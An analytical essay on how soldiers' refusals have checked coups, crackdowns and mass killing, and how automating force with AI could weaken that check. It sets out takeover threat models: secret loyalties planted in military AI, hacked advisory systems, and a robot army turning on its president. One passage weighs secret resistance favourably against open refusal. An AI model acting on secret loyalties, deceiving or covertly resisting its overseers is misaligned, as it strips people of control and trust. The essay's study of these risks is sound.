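Taiwan had one internal security official for every 132 people, and the Philippines had one for every 1,120 in the 1980s. If violence depended only on how many people a ruler employed to control the population, Taiwan should have been much more violent than the Philippines in those years.

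Taiwan and Chile are weaker evidence than they look, because violence might have fallen there anyway. New dictatorships often kill or exile their most active opponents in the first few years and then have fewer left to attack. The Philippines is more persuasive because violence rose during Marcos's rule, although he also faced a growing communist insurgency. Greitens also mentions 18 deaths a year under Brazil's military government and 1,280 a year under Argentina's. Those figures show how widely dictatorships differ, but not that the organisation of the security services caused the difference.

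Two cases fit the argument poorly. North Korea has one internal security agent or informant for every 40 people, yet Greitens says some of the world's worst abuses occur there. Close surveillance can evidently accompany extreme violence when a government wants both. In South Korea, the Gwangju killings of May 1980 took place under Chun, whose services she classes as unified. However, he was still consolidating power, and the killers were soldiers, not secret police.

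Her account also conflicts somewhat with Paine's. She expects a ruler who fears the population to recruit widely, while he expects a ruler who faces moderate protesters to surround himself with loyalists. This tension remains even if she is describing a secret police force, which tries to prevent protests, and he is describing an army, which deals with those that happen anyway. Paine extends his model to preventive repression and finds that the same reasoning applies. An intelligence officer who could work for the next government has a reason to overlook a dissident, just as a general has a reason to stay in barracks. If both accounts are right, a ruler who fears ordinary people has to choose between agents who understand them and agents who will certainly act against them.

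Preventing a military coup can therefore make soldiers and police less likely to refuse to keep a ruler in power or to commit atrocities. In the forty endgames, armies recruited from the ruler's own group were more likely to attack protesters, and on Greitens's evidence, security services recruited the same way also harm more civilians between uprisings. Someone who counted only failed coups would wrongly conclude that such a country's soldiers had become more reliable defenders of the constitution.

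### Killing civilians to defeat rivals in the government

Leaders can use mass killing to deal with disloyal colleagues. Many governments have killed civilians on a large scale where guerrillas were strong, to deprive the guerrillas of food, shelter and recruits. But in *Genocidal Consolidation*, van der Maat (2020) counts 31 occasions since 1945 when leaders began killing at least 10,000 civilians a year, and in 12 of them the government killed people in areas it securely controlled rather than in guerrilla areas. These 12 include Rwanda in 1994, Cambodia under Pol Pot and three campaigns under Mao Zedong.

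Van der Maat argues that dangerous rivals in a leader's own government are often the reason he starts a massacre, even though it creates new enemies and may provoke foreign intervention. If he can't arrest his rivals because they have their own supporters in the army and police, he begins by arming militias they don't control and sending these militias to attack an unpopular group. The militias gain loot and status from the violence. The attacks also force every local commander and official to decide whether to help, stand aside or resist. Most avoid trouble, which makes the leader look more popular than he is. Those who resist reveal whose side they are on, and he can kill or replace them one at a time. When his rivals have lost their local supporters, he removes the rivals too.

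If this is right, refusing to take part in a massacre can help the man who ordered it. In Rwanda, the prefect of Butare and the officers who called for an end to the killing identified themselves to the extremists as people to remove. Van der Maat reports that resistance was strongest where the extremists' rivals drew their support, and that local officials there became more likely to give in or step down as militias from other regions arrived. Within two weeks the extremists controlled the whole Hutu side of the state.

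The data fit the argument well, though there aren't many cases. Coups, attempted coups or rumours of them preceded 6 of the 12 massacres outside guerrilla areas. These massacres began after 2.1 percent of the years with such signs of rivalry and 0.3 percent of the years without them. Leaders purged powerful rivals in half of the 44 years when these massacres were under way, compared with 13 percent of other years and 11 percent of the years when governments were massacring civilians in guerrilla areas.

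Van der Maat also compares the ten leaders responsible with similar leaders who did not start massacres, and finds that the ten were less likely to be dead or in prison within five years. They were also less likely to lose power to rivals inside the regime, but that result falls just short of statistical significance.

The twelve massacres took place in only nine countries, and Mao was responsible for three of them. Van der Maat counts every massacre outside guerrilla areas as a possible case of his theory, whatever the leader's motive, so his classification doesn't show that leaders meant to weaken their rivals. A suspicious leader might attack both his colleagues and a hated minority without using one attack to help the other. The timing of the purges is evidence against that explanation, because the same leaders purged powerful rivals in only 3 of the 87 years when they were not carrying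 out such massacres. Rivalry is also far from enough to cause a massacre, since none followed in 286 of the 292 years with signs of rivalry.

A refusal in one role can lead a ruler to change the forces he uses in another, as may have happened in Yugoslavia. In March 1991, protests in Belgrade threatened Slobodan Milošević. Van der Maat reports that Milošević ordered the Yugoslav army to suppress them and the army refused, although its tanks appeared briefly on the city's streets. Over the next two years he purged the commanders who had opposed him, and the government secretly armed football hooligans to form militias. The wars that began in the summer of 1991 gave him other reasons to do both, but afterward the army had much less chance to refuse him again.

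### Orders that rulers never give

All these rulers acted on what they expected soldiers to do, which makes the historical record hard to interpret. If rulers avoid giving orders that soldiers would disobey, the number of recorded refusals will understate how many soldiers were unwilling to obey.

Suppose that 100 presidents want to close their parliaments. The army would refuse in 40 of the countries and obey in the other 60. Each president guesses his army's answer correctly four times out of five, and gives the order only if he expects the army to obey. Of the 40 presidents whose armies would refuse, 32 expect this and don't give the order, while 8 guess wrongly and are refused. Of the other 60, 48 give the order and succeed, while 12 hold back because they wrongly expect a refusal. A historian would find 8 refusals in 56 orders, a rate of 14 percent, although 40 percent of the armies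 would have refused. The historian would credit soldiers with saving 8 parliaments and miss the 44 others that survived because their presidents feared a refusal.

If rulers always guessed correctly whether their armies would obey, no army would ever visibly refuse. Most recorded refusals therefore result from rulers' mistakes, much as coups do in McMahon and Slantchev's model.

A hidden refusal does not necessarily protect anyone, because a ruler who expects one force to refuse may use another. The first numerical example shows how this can happen when only *t* changes. As the army's prospects after a transition improve, the ruler changes his choice of army.

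| Value of life after a transition (*t*) | Army the ruler chooses | Disloyalty that an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.48 | Competent | Coups, 20 to 27 percent of the time |
| 0.48 to 0.71 | Competent | Defections, 27 to 40 percent of the time |
| Above 0.71 | Personalist | Coups, 20 percent of the time |

When *t* exceeds 0.71, the ruler doesn't have a competent army, because it would defect more than 40 percent of the time. An observer therefore sees no defections and might wrongly think that armies there have no wish to abandon their rulers. Paine marks choices like the competent army's defection in grey in his tables, because they explain what the ruler does but never occur. The possibility of refusal protects nobody here, since the ruler has found soldiers who will fight.

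Self-coups are probably where the record most understates the protection that refusal provides. A president who drops the idea of closing parliament is still president, so he loses little by holding back, and he rarely has time to find other troops. If he expects the army to refuse, he will probably drop the plan without anyone outside the palace hearing of it. Brazil's draft decree of December 2022 became public only because the police and courts investigated it.

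A ruler facing a huge crowd can't drop the matter so easily, because the crowd will still be there if he gives no order. If he expects the army to refuse, he has to resign, make concessions or try anyway, and historians can see all of these. The bias is therefore smaller, provided that researchers study rulers who gave way early as well as those who ordered a crackdown. The main thing missing from the record is the ruler's earlier choice of army.

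For mass killing, the bias could go either way. A leader who expects his commanders to object may abandon the campaign, or he may give the killing to other men. Both leave few recorded refusals, but people survive only in the first case. A low number of refusals is therefore poor evidence that soldiers were willing to kill or that their unwillingness saved anyone.

Researchers could learn more about when rulers expect refusal by studying what they do just before an operation. Draft decrees and testimony about private meetings are the most direct evidence, but they usually become available only after a ruler has fallen. Personnel records may be easier to find. A ruler who replaces a garrison commander a week before a crackdown, or brings in troops from a distant province despite having others nearby, probably expected somebody to refuse.

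The best test would use changes in an army's reliability that the ruler didn't cause. If a reluctant chief of staff dies in an accident and the president sends troops into parliament two months later, the general's reluctance had probably deterred the president. A single case could be a coincidence, but a pattern across many countries would be hard to explain otherwise. Researchers would have to start with rulers who had a motive to give the order, whether or not they gave it. Greitens similarly points out that many studies of repression examine only the protests that took place, and so miss the governments that prevented people from protesting.

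### Whether the roles can be kept apart

The best objection to separating the three roles is that a massacre can be a way to seize or keep power. In Rwanda, extremists in the Hutu leadership used the killing of Tutsi to take over a divided state, so an officer who opposed the massacres was also resisting a seizure of power. In Indonesia, the mass killings that began in 1965 allowed General Suharto to sideline his superior, General Nasution, and remove President Sukarno, according to van der Maat. When a takeover and a massacre happen together, it may seem artificial to ask separately whether soldiers can stop each one.

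Struggles for power and mass killing overlap, but only to a limited extent. Nineteen of the 31 massacres on van der Maat's list targeted guerrilla areas, and he finds no significant link between those massacres and rivalry within the government. Most coups and self-coups involve no mass killing.

Even where the roles coincide, a refusal has to achieve different things in each. To stop the extremists from taking over Rwanda, the officers who opposed them had to win in the capital within days. Their troops exchanged gunfire and artillery fire with the Presidential Guard in and around Kigali for three days, but within two weeks the extremists had driven the officers from their posts. The prefect of Butare, who had no army, would have needed to hold out for months to protect the Tutsi there. The motives behind the two struggles were connected, but the struggles differed in how many people had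 to refuse, for how long, and how easily those people could be replaced.

The objection does change where we should look for protection against mass killing. Once the extremists controlled the state, they could replace almost anyone who refused. If the officers who fought the Presidential Guard in April 1994 had won, they might have saved more people than all the later refusals in Rwanda combined, even though they were fighting a takeover at the time.

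## What automating force would change in each of the three roles

All the rulers discussed so far had to consider whether people would obey them. A ruler whose machines could do the work of soldiers and police would have less to fear from refusal in all three roles. But human refusal has been much more effective in some roles than in others, so the public would lose more protection in those roles.

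### Two arguments about needing fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a report for Forethought that power is spread widely today because armies need soldiers, governments need officials and economies need workers. AI that outperformed the best human experts and could control robots would let a leader replace all these people with systems loyal only to him. They were describing AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, in April 2025. They think armies may rush to deploy it for fear of falling behind their rivals.

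Most of their argument is about taking power. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. An executive at an AI company might give the robots a secret loyalty that the army's tests fail to find. A few officials with far better hacking tools than anyone else might take over machines the army already owns. Two other points are about keeping power. They claim that even dictators rely on others, and warn that strikes might stop working if AI could replace the strikers. They mention atrocities mainly as something a ruler who no longer needed anyone might commit.

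Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which depending on security forces restrains a government. It can't antagonise the forces too much, or badly harm the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or let others do so. The forces can also refuse particular orders, as an organisation or as individuals.

Rulers' fear of being overthrown mainly limits what they can do to keep power. It protects civilians from mass killing only if soldiers see them as their own people, so it did not protect the Tutsi in Rwanda. The ability to decline orders could matter in all three roles, but refusals have had very different effects. A Brazilian general helped stop a power grab by declining to back it, but when a German policeman declined to shoot, someone else usually did so instead.

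Kulveit and colleagues also think AI might help governments predict unrest and shut it down before it puts real pressure on them. If so, surveillance could make the army's refusal a weaker check even without armed robots, because a ruler whose police keep control of the streets doesn't need to ask the army to save him.

### How much force armies and police have automated

As far as is publicly known, people still make nearly all decisions to use force against other people. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) distinguished partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, from fully autonomous ones, which choose and attack targets without a human. He wrote that the best AI systems were not reliable enough for full autonomy. Anthropic still held that view in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s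 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company was losing military business by saying so, which makes the claim more credible than most suppliers' statements about their own products.

In Ukraine, a drone pilot usually chooses the target, and software may steer the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv using ground robots and drones without infantry, but people steered the machines from a distance. The US military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the 2026 conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Some weapons, such as ships' guns that shoot down missiles, have fired without a human decision for decades, but a ruler can't use them to clear protesters from a square.

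Requiring a human to make the final decision can be a very weak safeguard. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments use for surveillance, policing or war. One of them is Israel's Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants whom the army might bomb. Among the dangers the paper lists is "weak user compliance that nullifies human oversight", meaning that the people who should check a system's output don't do it properly. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. That is hardly enough time to form an objection, so a force can lose much of its capacity to refuse even when a human still approves every attack.

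Police forces have used automation mainly to search for suspects. The systems that Sania and colleagues compared include facial recognition vans in Britain, licence plate cameras in the United States and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China's Xinjiang region. According to a leaked police bulletin, the Chinese platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. Police officers still had to make the arrests, and guards had to run the camps. Sania and colleagues rely on public information about systems that governments often keep secret, so automation may have gone further than they could see.

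### A hundred units

This invented example shows why automation affects a ruler's hold on power differently from his ability to kill. A state has 100 units of equal strength. The ruler needs 60 of them to hold power against a mass uprising and 10 to carry out a campaign of mass killing. Machines that always obey him replace *m* of the units. If he needs *n* units for a job, refusal stops him only when

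share of human units that refuse > (100 − *n*) / (100 − *m*)

When the right-hand side reaches 1, even a refusal by every human unit can't stop him.

| Machine units | Refusal needed to end the regime | Refusal needed to stop the killing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 40% | More than 90% |
| 10 | More than 44% | Impossible |
| 30 | More than 57% | Impossible |
| 50 | More than 80% | Impossible |
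| 60 | Impossible | Impossible |

With ten machine units, a regime can carry out the killing even if every soldier refuses, though soldiers could still bring down the regime almost as easily as before. The victims had little protection before automation, since the killing stopped only if more than nine in ten units refused. The regime's opponents had more protection, and they lose it more slowly as machines replace soldiers.

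The ruler needs 60 of his 100 units to put down the uprising, but far fewer than 60 machine units can be enough to save him. Suppose half the human units would refuse to attack. Without machines, he has 50 willing units and falls. If he replaces 20 units at random with machines, he has those 20 and half of the other 80, which gives him the 60 he needs. If he knows which units would refuse and replaces only those, 10 machine units are enough.

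The example probably understates the effect, because it treats people's willingness to refuse as fixed. A soldier who sees that machines will clear the square anyway has less reason to risk prison by refusing. Soldiers who mainly want to be on the winning side would also have less reason to refuse, because they would expect the ruler to win more often.

### Why a count of units says little about seizures

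Most units never fight during a seizure of power, and in the coordination model of coups they join whichever side they expect the others to join. Davidson told Filan that a plotter might need only 10 percent of an automated force to be secretly loyal to him, as long as the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The ten loyal units in the example above could not hold the country against an uprising, but they might take the capital while the other ninety waited for clear orders.

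One obvious safety rule for military machines is to do nothing when their orders are doubtful or contradictory. Like a soldier who refuses, a machine that followed this rule would not fire on a peaceful crowd or clear a village. In a coup, however, its inaction would help the plotters as soon as they held the president and the palace. To stop them, it would have to defend the lawful government without orders from whoever claimed to be in command, and few governments would want to buy such a weapon.

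Machines that always obeyed the head of state would make military coups harder and self-coups easier. They would act like a presidential guard that defends its president regardless of what it expects other units to do. Colonels considering a coup would know that they had to defeat the machines, and a president closing parliament could count on the machines to support him.

Automating force would also let a leader seize power faster. In Seoul in December 2024, officers in the chain of command could ask questions, and one of them held up the soldiers' helicopters for about forty minutes. If the president could have sent the helicopters himself, soldiers would probably have entered the National Assembly before most of its members arrived.

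A plotter may not need armed machines. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers take advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack the system and use it to tell all of these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Plotters have long seized radio stations to spread this kind of message, but here each officer would hear it from an adviser he trusts.

### What automation would cost in each role

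If refusal has helped mostly by stopping seizures of power, automating force would cause harm early, and mainly in democracies. In the invented case of 100 presidents who wanted to close their parliaments, 52 parliaments survived because the army refused or the president expected it to. If those presidents had machines they knew would obey, all 100 parliaments would close. The presidents would need only enough machines to control a few buildings in the capital, so an army that was still 95 percent human would offer much less protection than its size suggests.

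Automating the military would change slow takeovers less, because they rarely involve orders that soldiers could refuse. But Forethought worries that leaders could also replace civil servants with loyal AI, especially in bodies meant to check leaders' power, such as electoral commissions.

If refusal has mattered most when rulers were trying to keep power, the harm would grow gradually as a government automated more of its forces, and would fall mostly on people living under dictators. In the forty endgames, refusal accounted for perhaps three or four rulers' departures and about eight democratic transitions. These figures could well understate the harm. Rulers who used their armies often fell anyway, in some cases because the same soldiers later turned on them, which obedient machines would not do.

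The third possibility is that refusal has mattered most as a limit on mass killing, as Amodei suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Automation would then do the most harm, because a ruler could remove that limit by automating only a small part of his forces. But organisers of past mass killings could usually replace the men who refused, so removing refusal would have changed few of the death tolls. Machines might have changed them more by making killing cheaper and faster, or by encouraging leaders who would otherwise have doubted their commanders. They would also have removed the officers who controlled a region and could keep the killers out, as the Italians did.

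Automation could also save lives. Some of the soldiers in Beijing in 1989 killed people because they were frightened and angry and had no weapons except rifles. Machines don't panic, and they have no reason to loot or rape. Davidson told Filan that a president with a robot army would probably use it to make protesters go home rather than shoot them all, because he would want people to see his rule as legitimate. The protesters would survive but lose their best chance of removing him.

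The formula for deaths in a crackdown gives a rough estimate of this effect. In the earlier example, where the ruler replaced most of those who refused and the killers exceeded their orders, the toll was about 108 percent of what he had ordered. Machines that followed orders exactly would lower it to 100 percent. But the ruler decides how many deaths to order, and ordering 8 percent more would cancel the reduction.

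Automating force might prevent some massacres. According to van der Maat, leaders have used mass killing to build up militias against rivals they could not arrest. A leader whose machines could arrest those rivals would not need the massacre, though he might still want it for other reasons.

### Technicians, hackers and disloyal suppliers

Armed machines need people to repair, supply and program them, and those people can refuse too. In the case with 30 machine units and 70 human ones, suppose 3 of the human units service the machines. If the machines could run without them, 41 human units would have to refuse before the ruler dropped below the 60 he needs. If the machines stop when the 3 service units refuse, he loses 33 units, and 8 more refusals put him below 60. Refusal could even stop the killing again, though 61 of the 70 human units would have to refuse.

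This is a good reply to the claim that partial automation makes people powerless. But the ruler can identify the crucial technicians, and there are few enough that he can choose each one carefully and pay them well. They also work far from the victims. Nearly all of Milgram's volunteers obeyed when they had only a supporting task, and a technician charging batteries in a hangar is in much the same position.

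Machines that are already armed and charged can run for hours, so a strike by technicians would come too late to stop the seizure of parliament. It is more likely to stop a campaign of killing that lasts for months, if the ruler can't train replacements in that time. AI that could repair the machines would eventually remove this check too.

Hackers are a more serious worry for the ruler. Forethought points out that one AI company might design most of an army's systems, so a few flaws could expose a large share of them at once. An attacker could disable some machines and use the others. Rulers' vulnerability to such an attack is not reassuring, because Forethought treats it as a way for someone to seize power.

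Paine's model gives a rough idea of how much risk a ruler would accept in replacing soldiers with machines. In the earlier numerical example, a ruler facing moderate protesters did best with an army of loyalists, which gave him a 48 percent chance of surviving. Machines could fight as well as a competent army and would have no careers to protect under the next government. If they always obeyed, his chance of surviving would be 80 percent. If there is a chance *h* that a hacker or a disloyal supplier turns them against him, his chance of surviving is 0.8 × (1 − *h*), so he does better with machines as long as *h* is below 40 percent.

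Rulers would probably guard against disloyal machines as they have against disloyal generals, by buying several separate fleets and having them watch one another. The main human threat would be the engineer who controls the software, but the AI itself might also be disloyal. Davidson told Filan that a president might wrongly believe that his robots were loyal, use them to stage a coup, and later lose power to them. The president's loss of power would not return control of the government to the public.

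### Machines built to refuse

People could also build machines that refuse some orders. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, emphasises that Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

The constitution also forbids Claude to deceive the people it works for, sabotage a task or resist being shut down, though Claude may object openly and decline to take part. Anthropic reasons that an AI with mistaken values could do great harm by resisting in secret. But secret resistance saved lives in several of the human cases. Xu Feng pretended that his radio had broken, and Italian officers invented months of paperwork. An AI that refuses openly is more like General Xu Qinxian, whose superiors had plenty of time to replace him.

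Another limit is that the constitution covers only Claude's general-access models. Amodei said in his February statement that Anthropic has also built custom models for national security customers, so the constitution may not cover the models closest to the use of force.

Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to take part in coups, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage one. It suggests that orders pass through several officials or need approval from more than one, possibly with a veto for judges. It admits that such rules are hard to write. An AI may not know enough to judge whether an order is legal, the authorities may disagree during a constitutional crisis, and a commander could use another AI to draft a justification that gets past the safeguards.

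The difficulty of writing rules for law-following machines probably differs between the roles. There are few lawful reasons to stop elected members from entering their parliament, so a rule against it could be short and clear. A rule that distinguishes a riot from a protest is harder to write. In a war against guerrillas, the machine would have to identify civilians, which soldiers often get wrong or don't try to get right. Law-following machines may therefore be most useful against self-coups and least useful against mass killing.

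Mistaken refusals are another problem. Suppose a military AI judges correctly 99 times in 100 whether an order is lawful, and an army gives it 10,000 orders, one of them unlawful. It will probably refuse the unlawful order, but also about 100 lawful ones. Commanders would therefore see refusal almost entirely as a fault and want it fixed.

A ruler could also test a machine's loyalty by trying out thousands of orders on a copy, which he can't do with a general. Of the 100 presidents, 12 held back because they wrongly expected a refusal. If machines refused exactly as often as the human armies but every president could test them first, those 12 would go ahead, and 40 parliaments would survive instead of 52.

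Forethought also wants armies to develop their AI with several independent suppliers, so that no company can hide a loyalty in all of it. This would make it harder to take or keep power but easier to carry out a massacre. In the hundred-unit example, suppose that 60 units are machines and all the human units refuse. If one model runs every machine and has an even chance of refusing, a regime that needs all 60 survives half the time. If three suppliers' models each run 20 machines, and each independently has an even chance of refusing, the regime survives only one time in eight. But a massacre needs only 10 units, so one obedient model is enough. The victims escape half the time with one supplier, but only one time in eight with three.

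Some critics doubt that law or company rules can restrain AI at all. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that legal norms work through sanctions, which don't affect autonomous systems. This misses part of the proposal, since a machine trained to follow the law doesn't need to fear prison. But he is right that a deterrent would be lost, because prison sentences like those of South Korea's obedient police chiefs can't deter a machine. An essay in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, while a document a company writes for its own product does not. This objection matters because Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

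### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States has already had a dispute over a supplier's refusal. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued, among other things, that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops show every day.

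On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

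In this dispute a company refused, not an AI system. Anthropic declined to sell its product for certain purposes, but said it had no wish to be involved in operational decisions, which it regards as the military's job. A soldier can refuse when he sees the crowd in front of him, but a supplier has to refuse whole categories of use months or years in advance. This gives the customer time to find another supplier, and Amodei offered to help with the switch. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that even the judge who ruled for Anthropic in August left the Pentagon free to drop Claude. One company's refusal therefore can't keep autonomous weapons out of an army if a rival is willing to supply them.

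The America First Policy Institute, which supports the government, makes a serious argument that a company can't embed its product in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. A supplier's executives answer mainly to its owners, and voters can't remove them. But the Tunisian general who helped close parliament in 2021 also thought that obeying the elected president was democratic.

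A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes would offer little protection against a leader who had first changed the law. In a self-coup, the leader who gives the order usually also issues the decree that makes it look legal. Amodei argues that the law is also out of date, since the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying its measures "slim". Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority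 rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as Defense News reported. Such shutdowns would be mistaken refusals, and an army that can't distinguish them from principled refusals has good reason to avoid both.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Other suppliers will have noticed Anthropic's statement that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.
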